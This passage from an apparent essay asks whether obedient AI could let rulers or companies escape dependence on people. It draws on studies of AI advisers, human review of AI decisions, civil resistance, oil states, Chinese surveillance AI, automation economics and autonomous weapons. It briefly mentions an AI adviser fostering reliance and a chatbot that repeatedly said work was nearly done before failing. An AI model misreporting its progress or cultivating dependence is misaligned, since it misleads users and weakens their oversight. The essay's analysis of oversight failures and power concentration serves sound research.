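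Checking each message for bad advice would not be enough either, because an adviser can build reliance by recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Oberman finds that an outside limit on ε does cap how much guaranteed value the person loses, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure restores what the person has already lost.

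People in the model can only follow advice or carry on as before. A real driver who hears an unexpected recommendation may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, which is one of the best uses of advice. The model also leaves out the possibility that advice changes what people want. Finally, it assumes that reliance grows as the equation describes, so we need evidence on whether real people behave this way.

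### How people use advisers

The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that let the researchers study patterns without reading private chats. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that *could* lead someone to believe false things, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values.

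Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the study treats as making harm more likely. The potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's words unchanged. A few later said things like "it wasn't me" and regretted sending the messages.

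In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's suspicion that approval can reward reliance, although people's opinion of a chat straight afterwards is weak evidence of what happened to them next.

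*Who's in Charge?* doesn't count deference as a loss in itself. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS. Oberman would say that she has lost something, because she now depends on GPS. The paper is concerned with whether people act on accurate beliefs and their own values, while Oberman is concerned with what they could still secure if the advice went bad. Oberman's concern may hardly matter for a driver, who can ask for directions or buy a map. It matters more for a minister whose only source of information about 20 million taxpayers is the system that advises him.

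People seem to notice what they gain from AI more than what they might lose. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Most said AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling often mattered more to them than the AI's accuracy. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly said the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in many other ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

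The participants were aware of some of the risks of using AI. A medical student whose chatbot had invented an investment figure said he couldn't lose trust in it because he had never had any. Others worried about becoming dependent or, as one put it, "getting dumb", but had no plans to use AI less.

Most of the gains were in everyday tasks, clearer thinking, emotions and relationships. Fewer people felt better able to deal with large institutions, and a German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. Beacock and colleagues warn that a stronger feeling of agency may not bring lasting or material gains. All the participants used AI daily, so the study can't show how people who gave it up felt. But it suggests that people could hand over much of their real authority while feeling more in control.

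### Checking the machine's work

Many organisations try to keep control by having a person approve what the machine proposes. Manheim and Homewood warn that this can make an automated process look as if it involves human judgement when it doesn't. A car's fuel injectors work too fast for anyone to approve each injection, so engineers set limits in advance. They can do this because they can describe nearly every situation an injector will meet. Nobody can describe a country's tax affairs that completely, so the minister will also need people who can recognise a bad decision.

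Experiments suggest that people often don't remain in control when an AI obeys them. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a management researcher, had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately, apparently because they made less effort. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90 percent of the time.

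In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is a problem for human oversight because, as AI improves, a person who intervenes becomes more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Oversight can still be useful for preventing a rare disaster or an abuse of power, which average accuracy hardly measures.

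*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that giving people explanations and confidence scores hasn't reliably improved how people and AI perform together. It counts approval as meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and overrule the system in practice. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the person who gave it may take the blame for something they couldn't control. Sienicki and Sienicki add that reviewers need competence and time. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so these conditions may become harder to meet.

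Most plans for the tax office would fail for lack of time alone. If the minister hired 100 reviewers to approve all 20 million returns, each would have to handle 800 a day, or one every 36 seconds. If the system mistreated one taxpayer in 10,000, a reviewer would see such a case about once every two and a half weeks, among some 10,000 correct ones. Reviewers would be very unlikely to stay alert. They would do better to let most returns through and spend an hour on each of the few thousand where a mistake would do the most damage, though a person or a system would have to choose those returns.

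The minister could at least find out whether the reviewers catch wrong decisions before approving them. Airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. A tax office could similarly slip 100 decisions it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work each month and count how many they stop. If they stop only five, the minister knows the approvals are a formality. If they stop 95, he knows the reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant, but he still can't be sure they would catch mistakes that only the system would understand.

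## How much have rulers depended on people's cooperation?

Planting mistakes for reviewers to find helps a minister who wants to stop wrong decisions, but it doesn't restrain one who ordered them. La Boétie and Sharp thought that a ruler's need for other people restrains him. The fear that obedient AI will concentrate power likewise assumes that rulers have shared power largely because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. If that is false, replacing those people with machines would matter much less.

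Every ruler has needed some people, but it is harder to show that this need made rulers give them a say, because a ruler can also take what he needs by force. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made workers scarce. Peasants in England gradually gained their freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound peasants there to the land.

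### When soldiers refuse

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) is the best-known test of whether rulers fall when people stop cooperating. It compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. It counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

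Campaigns seem to have been much more likely to succeed when soldiers and police stopped obeying orders. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when security forces did this on a large scale, not when a few soldiers deserted. Among nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. For example, a campaign that was half as likely to succeed as to fail without defections would be 23 times as likely to succeed as to fail with them. This doesn't mean that campaigns with defections succeeded 46 times as often, which would be impossible because about half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded anyway. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so it is imprecise.

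In Serbia in 2000, police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on demonstrators. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), some later explained that they thought they saw a friend or a cousin in the crowd. A machine that always obeys would not refuse an order for such a reason.

But soldiers may also desert a ruler because he is already losing. The data show whether defections happened during a campaign, not whether they came before or after its turning point, so the figure of 46 may greatly exaggerate their effect. Governments also crush some movements before anyone records them, which makes protest look more successful than it is. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge both problems. They had also expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. *Disaggregating Defection*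 (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) still describes the evidence on this question as limited and mixed.

About 48 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. Civilian officials can change sides even if the army doesn't, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. In South Africa, many white business owners began to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions, as Chenoweth recalls in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). A ruler with an army of machines would therefore still be vulnerable to strikes, at least until machines also did much of the country's work.

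A ruler's dependence on people does not necessarily lead to democracy. Finlay, in *Deconstructing Nonviolence and the War-Machine*, warns that organised non-cooperation can be as useful to fascists as to democrats. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar joined protests led by young people. The president could not rule without the soldiers' support and fled, but the unit's colonel then became president and the soldiers kept much of the power.

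### Why protest now fails more often

Chenoweth later extended the count of campaigns to 2019, using a slightly different time limit for success. Campaigns in the last decade of that count succeeded much less often.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

In the 1990s, 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group that Chenoweth directs, looks specifically at mass movements for democracy and says about 90 percent of them have failed since 2010.

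In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the declining success of nonviolent campaigns mainly on changes in the movements themselves, though such a decline would also be expected if rulers were becoming less dependent on people. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010. Movements had also come to rely on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than strikes do. Armed rebellions have had a similar decline in success, which suggests that governments have become better at defeating opponents in general.

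By 2025 Chenoweth gave more weight to the behaviour of security forces. Harvard Magazine reports that these forces are defecting less often, and that governments have learned to prevent defections by purging officers whose loyalty they doubt, training soldiers not to sympathise with crowds, and leaving some of the worst repression to mercenaries or foreign troops. Activists often cite Chenoweth's finding that governments have almost always given way once 3.5 percent of the population joined a campaign. Protesters in Bahrain passed that level, but Saudi Arabia sent troops and the movement failed.

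Governments still find people willing to kill for them. The Peace Science Digest reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings had become less common.

Even without robots, rulers reduced their dependence on the population by choosing more carefully whom to depend on, and this seems to have helped them. Obedient machines would take the same strategy further, because a ruler would not have to keep checking their loyalty, as he does with the people he chooses.

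### Armies and the vote

A commentary in Project Syndicate argues that both world wars widened the right to vote because governments had to reward soldiers and their families. It predicts that automated warfare will move power away from the people again. It offers no data, but some laws fit the argument well. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The same law let men who had served in the war vote at 19 and barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In the United States, campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971, during the Vietnam War, they got the voting age lowered to 18.

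However, states have often conscripted people without giving them the vote, and some people have won the vote without conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no mass army. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union sent tens of millions of people to fight in the Second World War and held no free elections afterwards. Switzerland conscripted men for generations while denying women the vote in national elections until 1971. Linking the vote to fighting can also give people a reason to exclude those who don't fight.

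The evidence on taxing the rich is more systematic. In 2012 the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage published a study of inheritance taxes in many countries between 1816 and 2000. They compared changes in tax rates in countries that mobilised for mass warfare with changes elsewhere in the same years. Mass mobilisation was followed by much higher taxes on large inheritances, while extending the vote made little difference. They argue that once the state had conscripted poor men to fight, many people thought it fair to make the rich contribute more in tax.

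The vote alone didn't achieve much in this case, which is a problem for anyone who expects voters to make the owners of AI share their profits. But wars are also expensive, and governments may have taxed the rich because they needed money quickly. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, then fell to 25 percent by 1925, after the soldiers had come home.

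The right to vote lasted much longer. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. This is encouraging because it suggests that a right can last after the bargain that produced it has ended. But both governments still needed the same people to work and pay taxes.

Conscription may also affect how an army behaves at home. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, argue that protesters can easily tell whether an army consists of conscripts and expect conscripts to refuse to shoot. If so, mass protests should begin more often in countries with conscript armies. It is hard to measure whether conscripts refuse more often, because a ruler who expects them to refuse may send other forces. Margulies and Johnson (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, therefore study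 the ruler's decision to deploy the army as well as what the soldiers do.

Soldiers can disobey a president without saying so. IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes armies that resist orders to use force by staying in their barracks or avoiding direct clashes with civilians. Designers would have to build this behavior into a machine in advance, and the president could order them not to.

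Mercenaries free a ruler from bargaining with his citizens, but he still has to keep them loyal. Project Syndicate notes that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine, which spares the populations of Moscow and St Petersburg. In June 2023 Wagner, one of the mercenary groups, marched towards Moscow. A ruler who could count on machines to obey him wouldn't have this problem, so the record of mercenaries probably understates how much machines would help him.

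### Income that needs few workers

Oil income is the closest historical parallel to income from AI. Drago and Laine base their "intelligence curse" on the idea that oil money lets a government neglect its citizens.

In his 2013 review of the evidence, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, the political scientist Michael Ross looked at 114 countries that were autocracies in 1960 or when they later became independent. Those with more oil income per person generally spent less of the period up to 2006 as democracies, and none with a high oil and gas income successfully became democratic. He also cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

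The effect is clearest in existing autocracies, where oil helps the government survive. Studies disagree about whether oil makes democracies more stable, has no effect on them, or can help destroy poorer ones. Because few democracies are rich in oil, researchers have also studied local governments within democracies. In the United States, Brazil and Argentina, elected officials tended to stay in office longer after a windfall. After Brazilian local governments received extra federal money, candidates for mayor were less educated and random audits found more corruption.

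In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil and mineral wealth harms democracy. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, and Saudi Arabia, for example, was not a democracy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They also considered what might have happened to those countries without the resources. On the whole they found no harm to democracy, and in some tests the resources seemed to help.

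Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, until governments nationalised the industry and took the profit. A study that goes back to 1800 therefore includes a long period when many rulers got little from their country's oil.

This reply is persuasive because the theory is about a ruler's income, not the resources underground. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, much of it from the Middle East and North Africa, and Ross admits that researchers don't agree on how oil has its effect. It also raises the question of who would receive the profits from AI. If private companies kept them, the government would have to tax or bargain with those companies, and might come to depend on a few executives instead of millions of workers.

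### Institutions that came before the money

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and gave women the same voting rights as men in 1913. Oil companies found Norway's first large oilfield in 1969, so Norwegians already controlled their government when the oil money arrived.

Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, looks for the same pattern in the economic growth of 87 countries. He uses an index of institutional quality that runs from 0 for the worst institutions to 1 for the best. Work that he did with two colleagues gives this estimate:

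effect on yearly growth = (−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality) × resource exports as a share of GDP

When a country's resource exports equal 20 percent of its GDP, they are associated with annual growth that is 2.9 percentage points lower under the worst institutions, 1.3 points lower under middling ones, and 0.2 points higher under the best. The effect turns from negative to positive at an institutional quality score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reached.

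These numbers are less reliable than they look. When Torvik left out the African countries, the estimate for institutions fell from 15.40 to 11.01 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. The numbers also measure economic growth, and a dictatorship's economy can grow quickly without anyone gaining the vote.

Wiens, a political theorist, explains Norway more directly. In the model in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013), a ruler and citizens bargain over how far institutions will limit the ruler. The result depends on how much the ruler needs the citizens' support and whether they can credibly threaten to withdraw it. The threat is credible only if withdrawing support wouldn't leave them worse off than cooperating. Landlords in eastern Europe needed the labor of their scarce peasants, but many peasants had no safe way to withhold it.

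If strong limits on the ruler exist before the oil money arrives, he has to keep bargaining and the limits survive. Without them, the money removes his main reason to accept limits at all. Wiens concludes that advising such a ruler to reform his institutions is largely futile, because the ruler has no reason to follow the advice. Wiens would rather reduce the ruler's reliance on the money. If the same is true of AI, countries should strengthen their courts and elections while the government still needs people's cooperation.

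Botswana and Venezuela fit the model less neatly. Botswana became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit the following year. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and gave up power. Its new national institutions can hardly have been well established when the diamonds were found, though its older traditions of public assembly may have helped. Venezuela had depended on oil for decades when it became a democracy in 1958, two years before Ross's data begin, and it stayed democratic for about 40 years. Saying that Botswana's institutions must have been strong and Venezuela's weak would make the theory impossible to disprove if the outcomes were the only evidence.

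### Cameras, police and protest in China

The other cases are only analogies for AI, but there is also some direct evidence. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments prevent unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported between 2014 and 2020 with the governments' purchasing records. Local police tended to buy more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after a period of unusual unrest.

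Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places where the police already had more AI. They used weather because it affects how likely people are to protest and the police can't control it. Checking whether unrest fell after police bought AI wouldn't have isolated the technology's effect, because the most troubled places buy the most AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI, roughly the difference between a typical place and a well-equipped one, reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just a sign of modern or competent local government. But local governments chose how much AI to buy, and the simplest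 version of the main estimate was only weakly significant, so the true effect could be quite different.

A year after buying AI, the police also recruited fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The police still needed people, but fewer of them had to face a crowd. The tax office made a similar but larger change when it replaced its clerks.

Facial recognition may also weaken people's influence in a way that can't be seen in the studies of defection. A nonviolent campaign wins over soldiers partly by confronting them with a large crowd. If the police can identify the organisers early and frighten everyone else into staying home, no crowd forms and no soldier has to decide whether to shoot. Soldiers then get fewer chances to refuse, even though the ruler may need them just as much as before.

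Selling AI to police can lead to further sales. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including software for private customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. In later work, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest.

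Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason China's government is stable. In November 2022, after the period their data cover, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions. The protests spread even though the police had cameras and the means to identify many of the protesters, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

### Rulers who still needed somebody

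The small Gulf monarchies show what can happen when a government hardly needs its own citizens' work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Most citizens live comfortably on jobs and services that the state pays for largely from oil and gas, but they can't vote their rulers out. The foreign workers have even less political power, although these countries do need them. An employer can replace any one of them, and the government can deport those who organise a strike.

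This complicates the historical premise in two ways. Governments can treat people generously without needing their work, so the worst predictions about an automated economy may be wrong. And people whose work is essential may still have no influence if they are easy to replace one at a time, because they lack the credible threat in Wiens's model.

Kuwait had gone further than its neighbours by giving an elected parliament real power to obstruct the government. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The kings in Tilly's history often needed a parliament to approve new taxes, but the emir didn't, because oil paid for most state spending.

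But even these rulers rely on soldiers, foreign workers and foreign allies. No ruler in the studies could do without people, and a ruler's chance of success may not rise gradually as he needs fewer of them. In the example with 1,000 agents, replacing 50 people with machines barely helped the ruler, whereas replacing 200 made his success almost certain. A historian who had only seen rulers replace 50 people could easily conclude that replacing people makes little difference.

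## How much human work will AI replace?

Those who fear rule by a few and those who fear gradual disempowerment both assume that AI can replace people in most kinds of work. Rulers in the historical record always needed other people to work for them. Whether a future ruler would need them depends on how capable AI becomes and how tasks depend on one another.

### The last tenth of a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job." In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes two ways this could turn out. A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents could spend the time on strategy, and the better and cheaper service could attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work to do, and the firm would need fewer lawyers.

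Economists call two things *substitutes* if having more of one reduces the need for the other. Document-review software, for example, is a substitute for junior lawyers. Two things are *complements* if having more of one makes the other more useful, as quick document review does for a good strategist. A *bottleneck* is a task that limits the result no matter how well everything else goes. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because people then give more attention to the bottlenecks. Forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do will therefore overstate how many people it displaces.

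Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to the whole economy and call the bottlenecks "weak links". Suppose a product needs ten tasks, and Y₁ to Y₁₀ are the amounts of each that get done. One version of their formula is

output = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

If the amount done of each of the ten tasks is 10, output is 1. If machines do ten times as much of nine tasks while people do the same amount of the tenth as before, output rises to 5.3. Even with an infinite amount of the nine tasks, output would only reach 10.

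In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth in the United States reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. The historical data behind these simulations is less reliable than the theory. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

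### When wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens as machines take over the last tasks that only people could do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level, and this level rises over time.

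At first this raises wages, because the economy produces more and still needs people for the harder tasks. But people have to crowd into fewer and fewer of those tasks. Eventually there are too many people for the work that is left, and some have to compete with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With K units of machinery and L units of labour, this happens when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks.

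Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, so the critical share is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. Their formula gives these results if the amount of machinery never changes:

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage (first row = 100) | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 82% |
| 60% | 104 | 67% |
| 70% | 86 | 46% |
| 80% | 46 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 37 | 18% |

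Total income rises by 70 percent from the first row to the last, while wages fall by almost two-thirds. Wages reach their lowest level when nearly a fifth of all tasks still need people. Investment can delay this. With ten times as much machinery, the critical share would be 98 percent, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment.

They simulate four versions of the race. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, a burst of automation makes wages collapse but leaves many hard tasks for people, and wages start to recover around the ninth year.

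Korinek and Suh also find that if production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or certain minerals, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always need people. But a society could reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these could keep wages growing. They call these "nostalgic jobs", a term that understates the importance of judges, who can refuse a government's requests.

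### Why scarce work might keep its value

The opposing case starts from farming, which employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs fewer than 2 percent now. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), real income per worker is about 25 times its eighteenth-century level, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. Machines made corn so cheap that a pound costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs $4. Most of the difference pays for work that machines do badly, such as driving, stocking shelves and fixing flat tyres.

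On this view, workers should hope that AI is far better than they are at whatever it takes over, because its work would then be almost free and people would spend their money on the things that still need human labour. An AI that was only slightly better would take jobs without making anything much cheaper.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely machines are to do all human work. Korinek and Suh also find that wages keep rising if enough hard tasks remain and automation isn't too fast, and AI Frontiers accepts that if machines did everything, their owners would get nearly all the income. But AI Frontiers considers full automation far off, because AI would also have to master physical work and people would have to want robots to serve them. If it did happen, political systems would have to share out the gains, and AI Frontiers points out that the Swing Riots helped bring about Britain's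 Reform Act of 1832. However, that act gave the vote to much of the middle class, not to the labourers who had rioted.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) doubts that people will keep doing bottleneck work, which he defines as work that has to expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. He shows that if AI can in principle do everything and computing power keeps growing, automating all of this work will become worthwhile. People may keep some "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without. Wages stay above zero and on average exceed today's, but workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

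This matters more for power than the level of wages does. In Restrepo's model, people can be better paid than they are now and still do no work that anything important depends on. His examples of possible bottlenecks include policing and national security, while he classes judging cases, for example, as supplementary work, so a country that followed his examples would automate its police but might keep human judges.

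Other recent models also distinguish workers' pay from their importance. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied, even as workers' share of income fell. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models workers' income near full automation as a balance between the loss of tasks that need people and the help machines give the people still doing such tasks.

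Some economists expect automation to stop well short of replacing all human work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find that if each firm had to pay for its own computer-vision system, automation would be worthwhile for only about 11 percent of the work such systems could affect, measured by pay. The share rises sharply if one supplier spreads the cost over many customers, which is how companies sell AI now. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the final bottleneck, because people would still have to verify the work even if AI did 99 percent of it. This would protect checkers' jobs only where someone insists that the work be checked.

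### What the figures of 2026 measure

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of AI on complete pieces of paid work. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

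This doesn't mean that AI could replace 41 percent of freelancers, because someone has to check which projects it got right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client has 100 projects for which a freelancer would charge $600 each. Trying the AI first costs $110 a project, mostly to pay someone to check the result, and a freelancer redoes the failures. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the bill rises from $60,000 to $69,500. At 21 percent it falls slightly, to $58,400, and at 41.3 percent it falls to about $46,200. A year ago this client would have had no reason to use AI, but now the client would save almost a quarter of the cost. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, so it doesn't measure how much of the work of nurses or soldiers AI could do.

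In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The first figure doesn't measure who decided what to write, and engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. That is roughly the job Amodei described, in which people do the last 10 percent.

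Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It based this estimate on its own models' ratings. The estimate comes closer to measuring control, because whoever leads a project makes many of the choices in it. AI companies employ few people, so replacing their staff would barely affect national employment. But Forethought's argument about secret loyalties depends on whether a company still has employees who would notice them.

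Employment in the wider economy has changed much less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The gap is about 4.5 percent, and its size depends on whether that trend would have lasted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

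Some companies have laid people off and given AI as the reason. Block, a payments company, announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. But the study attributes the missing jobs mainly to employers hiring fewer people. This probably reduces resistance, because someone who was never hired can't go on strike and may not know that AI is doing the job.

Call centres are among the most likely places for AI to replace workers first. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that global employment in them is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, after eight straight quarters of year-on-year decline, the first since 2009. Yet in the Philippines, employment in contact centres and related services rose by about 4 percent in 2025, to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in SunStar's *PH contact centers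 add 60K jobs amid AI*. These figures cover more kinds of work than Revelio's, and some of the jobs may have moved to the Philippines from richer countries.

AI can now do much more than employers have used it for, which is what we would expect if it spreads slowly. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages still depends on workers nearly as much as it did in 2023.

### Soldiers and police

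AI could replace soldiers and police with little effect on total employment, because they are a small part of the workforce. That could still be the most important change, since a ruler who controls the soldiers and police can force many other people to keep working.

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so the person who activates it may not know what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). With a remotely operated drone, a person may still make every decision to attack. Public information often doesn't show how involved people were in a particular strike, so it is hard to tell how far armies have already automated combat.

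In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote US policy on these weapons in 2023 explains that it doesn't require a human decision before each use of force, though many people believe it does. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before the military starts acquiring them and one before it uses them. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the president ordered an updated policy in June and told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". His memo also requires that the use of AI comply with the Constitution and protect civil liberties. The hard case, which Forethought raised, is a commander's order that conflicts with the law.

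On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. He named the preparations Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. The name is an odd choice for a robot force because the longbow made the king depend on thousands of common archers.

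The command is still a concept. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives October 1, 2027 as the target date. The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need one. The army also has its own plan to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and mine-clearing systems by fiscal year 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

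The same plan adds drone and robotics specialists to all the units that could use them, so for now the army is changing soldiers' jobs more than it is eliminating them. People still choose what a weapon may attack, activate it, repair it and judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. They also search houses, guard prisoners and hold towns, none of which is on the army's list. Police work is more like these jobs than like artillery, because most rulers want to govern the population rather than destroy it, and a drone that can kill a protester can't easily arrest one. Armies will therefore probably automate killing at a distance long before anyone automates the daily work of keeping people obedient, although a ruler who can credibly threaten to kill this way may need less of that daily work.

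International rules on autonomous weapons are at an early stage. On November 21, 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the countries in a UN weapons convention agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be legally binding. The convention works by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

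Even a binding agreement might do little about a ruler who uses such weapons at home. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A government that sent armed robots against demonstrators could say that the rules didn't apply.

### How little replacement would be enough

People could lose the ability to block decisions long before AI could do everything. A strike succeeds only if the strikers can go without pay for longer than the employer can go without them. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who hadn't joined the strike kept at least half the flights running. The strike failed, although it took years to rebuild the workforce.

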